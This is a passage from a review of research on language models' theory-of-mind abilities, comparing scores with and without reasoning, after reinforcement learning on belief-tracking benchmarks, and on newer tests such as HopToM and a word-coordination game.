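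Thinking mattered more on new stories based on Ullman's alterations. There were 14 questions, and a model got half a mark if its reasoning was nearly right or if it corrected itself when asked why. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with thinking and 7 without. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and the other two models scored 9 each.

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes", and later reads the label. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer, explaining that Jake had packed the box. A single follow-up question brought out the right answer, which fits the release reading that de Haan and colleagues favour.

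De Haan and colleagues also found that Claude took people's perspectives without being prompted to. One question was whether Ama thought Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. In its reasoning summary, Claude noted that the story reveals only what Hannah believes about Ama's thoughts, and distinguished this from what Ama herself thinks. SimToM uses a special prompt to elicit a similar step. They acknowledge that the summary may not faithfully record how Claude reached its answer.

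All the models did badly on two kinds of alteration, transparent containers and objects placed on containers instead of in them. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers, and no model earned any other points on these four questions. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve such problems by picturing the scene. Claude's reasoning about a flower that someone moves while Adu is away suggests a simpler explanation. It classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look in the old place, without accounting for the flower being in plain sight.

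### A tendency to assume people are mistaken

De Haan and colleagues also reprint scores that Kim and colleagues collected for their work on thought-tracing. The first two columns show scores on ParaphrasedToMi. The FANToM scores use the same all-or-nothing marking as before.

| Model | False belief | True belief | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 11.1% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 28.3% |
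| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 37.9% |

De Haan and colleagues treat these results as support for reasoning models. The FANToM scores for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do support them, but the ParaphrasedToMi scores provide much weaker support. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini answered nearly every false-belief question correctly but failed most of the true-belief ones. It led GPT-4o by 61 points on false-belief questions, but its average score was only 4.5 points higher. SimToM often produced the same trade-off in older models.

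More effort made this problem worse for o3-mini and better for o1, so there is no general rule about longer reasoning here.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. De Haan and colleagues mostly used short stories and graded the explanations as well as the answers. Gong and colleagues used thousands of multiple-choice questions, a tight output cap, and one test on which shortcuts do very well. When they removed the answer options, which made their test more like De Haan and colleagues' open questions, their reasoning models did much better.

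De Haan and colleagues' 14 altered questions are too few to measure the benefit of thinking precisely, and the models didn't all get the same follow-up questions. Gong and colleagues have plenty of data but can't separate bad reasoning from unfinished reasoning. The ToMATO result is the hardest to explain away because reasoning lowered scores in all five pairs and the questions have only four options, though an unknown number of those responses may also have been unfinished.

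### Training on theory-of-mind tests

Developers could also use reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions themselves. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They used 3,200 questions, some in the style of Hi-ToM and the rest from ExploreToM. A model received a reward for formatting its reasoning and answer correctly and a larger one for getting the answer right. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to reproduce correct answers without reasoning.

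The table gives accuracy on fourth-order questions, which the training left out:

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5B | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3B | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7B | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7B, long-context version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Accuracy rose greatly at every model size, but the reasoning did not improve as much. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote shorter and shorter responses during training. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter, and the two smallest models often just repeated an answer or parts of the prompt. The 7B models' responses stayed about the same length, and the long-context version usually gave a readable account of who knew what.

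Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the reasoning from 0 to 1 for coherence and accuracy. The long-context 7B model's rating rose from 0.52 to 0.72, and the 3B model's from 0.42 to 0.60. DeepSeek-V3 got a higher rating, 0.83, but answered only 58.7% of the questions correctly. If good reasoning were the main source of the trained models' accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 should have done better than they did.

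GPT-4o-mini was also given the trained models' reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8% with the long-context 7B model's full reasoning, and to 77.3% with the concluding sentence deleted. With the 3B model's reasoning, the scores were 76.2% and 55.8%. The larger model's reasoning was clearly more useful, but deleting the concluding sentence doesn't remove every mention of the answer. Because of Hi-ToM's shortcut, reasoning that correctly followed only the first person in the question would often be enough.

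Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found signs of such shortcuts. They trained a 7B model on Hi-ToM's first three orders of belief, and its accuracy rose with difficulty, from 73.3% on first-order questions to 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it had never trained on. Training only on fourth-order questions cut its first-order score from 65.8% to 35.0%. A model that had learned to work through nested beliefs one at a time shouldn't get worse at first-order questions.

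The skill didn't transfer well either. Across seven combinations of training sets, scores on OpenToM stayed between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model with step-by-step prompting. Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised accuracy on those questions from 27.0% to 91.5%, but the model became slightly worse at listing who in the same conversations knew a fact.

Better training questions give better results. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B model on OpenToM, in which they had found no shortcut, and tested it on other questions from the same set:

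| Training | All questions | Exact location, second order | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 33.0% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 83.1% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 78.7% | 71.0% | 36.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 85.0% | 76.0% |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both methods use reinforcement learning, but only one lets the model write out its reasoning. Written reasoning raised the score by 10 points overall and by 40 on questions about feelings, where step-by-step prompting barely helped GPT-4-Turbo. On ExploreToM, where shortcuts work, the order of the three methods reversed, although all of them scored between 94% and 96%. Training on ExploreToM also lowered the model's score on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to about 35%.

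Reinforcement learning can teach a fairly small model to reason in ways that improve its answers, but it rewards a shortcut just as much when the questions can be answered with one.

### Scores in late 2026

You and colleagues' test, HopToM, is the best recent check on nested beliefs. They built 100 interactions, wrote each as both a story and a dialogue, and made sure that every layer of the main questions depends on a different event. The questions have no answer options. These are the October 2026 scores when models answered directly, without thinking:

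| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

People found the questions hard too, averaging 33.3%, but they answered from memory and couldn't reread the stories.

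Reasoning made a large difference. The next table averages the four models' scores on the hardest questions:

| Method | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Thinking switched on | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Thinking, then a program works out the answer | 83.2% | 85.8% |

The first row's question set includes dialogues and the second's covers only stories, but the gaps are too large for that difference to matter much. Trained reasoning helped these models most where Gong and colleagues' account predicts it would hurt. A step-by-step prompt produced only about half of that gain.

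In the last row, the model turns the story into a record of who saw each event and who knew they had. A program then finds the event that settles each layer of the question. When You and colleagues supplied correct records for 90 of the questions, the program answered all of them correctly, compared with 73.1% when it used the models' own records. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well when they applied the program's rules themselves, so they mostly lacked a good procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash couldn't apply the rules reliably and scored 29.2% and 34.4%.

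On the older Hi-ToM, the four models scored between 62.5% and 80.3% with step-by-step prompting, and between 81.9% and 87.6% with the record and program. The second range is close to the ceiling, which is 88.5% if You and colleagues scored both copies of each question.

Newer models aren't clearly ahead on the broader tests when they have to reply with only their chosen option. In *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-Luna scored 73.8% on a sample of ToMBench and 81.9% on a sample of ToMATO, no better than GPT-4o did in Gong and colleagues' tests. These figures call for caution because *Jev-ToM* also reports 81.6% on ToMATO for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, far above the 60.5% that Shinoda and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

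In some situations, models still need an explicit prompt to consider what others know or think. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model each get a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In an invented example, a baker and a pilot might choose among "flour", "runway", "dawn" and "house". If both know the other's job, the expected choice is "dawn", because both start work early. If only the baker knows the other's job, it is "runway". If neither knows, it is "house", which is unrelated to either job.

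Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations, whatever the prompt. When neither player knew the other's job, it struggled unless prompted to consider the other player's identity and knowledge. Most of the other 13 models made the expected choice in only 10% to 30% of these games even with this prompt, and almost never without it. Rocca and colleagues ran only ten games for each combination of model, prompt and situation. Their expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's job, since a baker who doesn't know about the pilot can't be sure whether "runway" or "house" is the neutral word. Still, the usual error was to choose a word linked to the model's own profession, and reminding Gemini 3.1 Pro that the other player didn't know that profession often prevented this.
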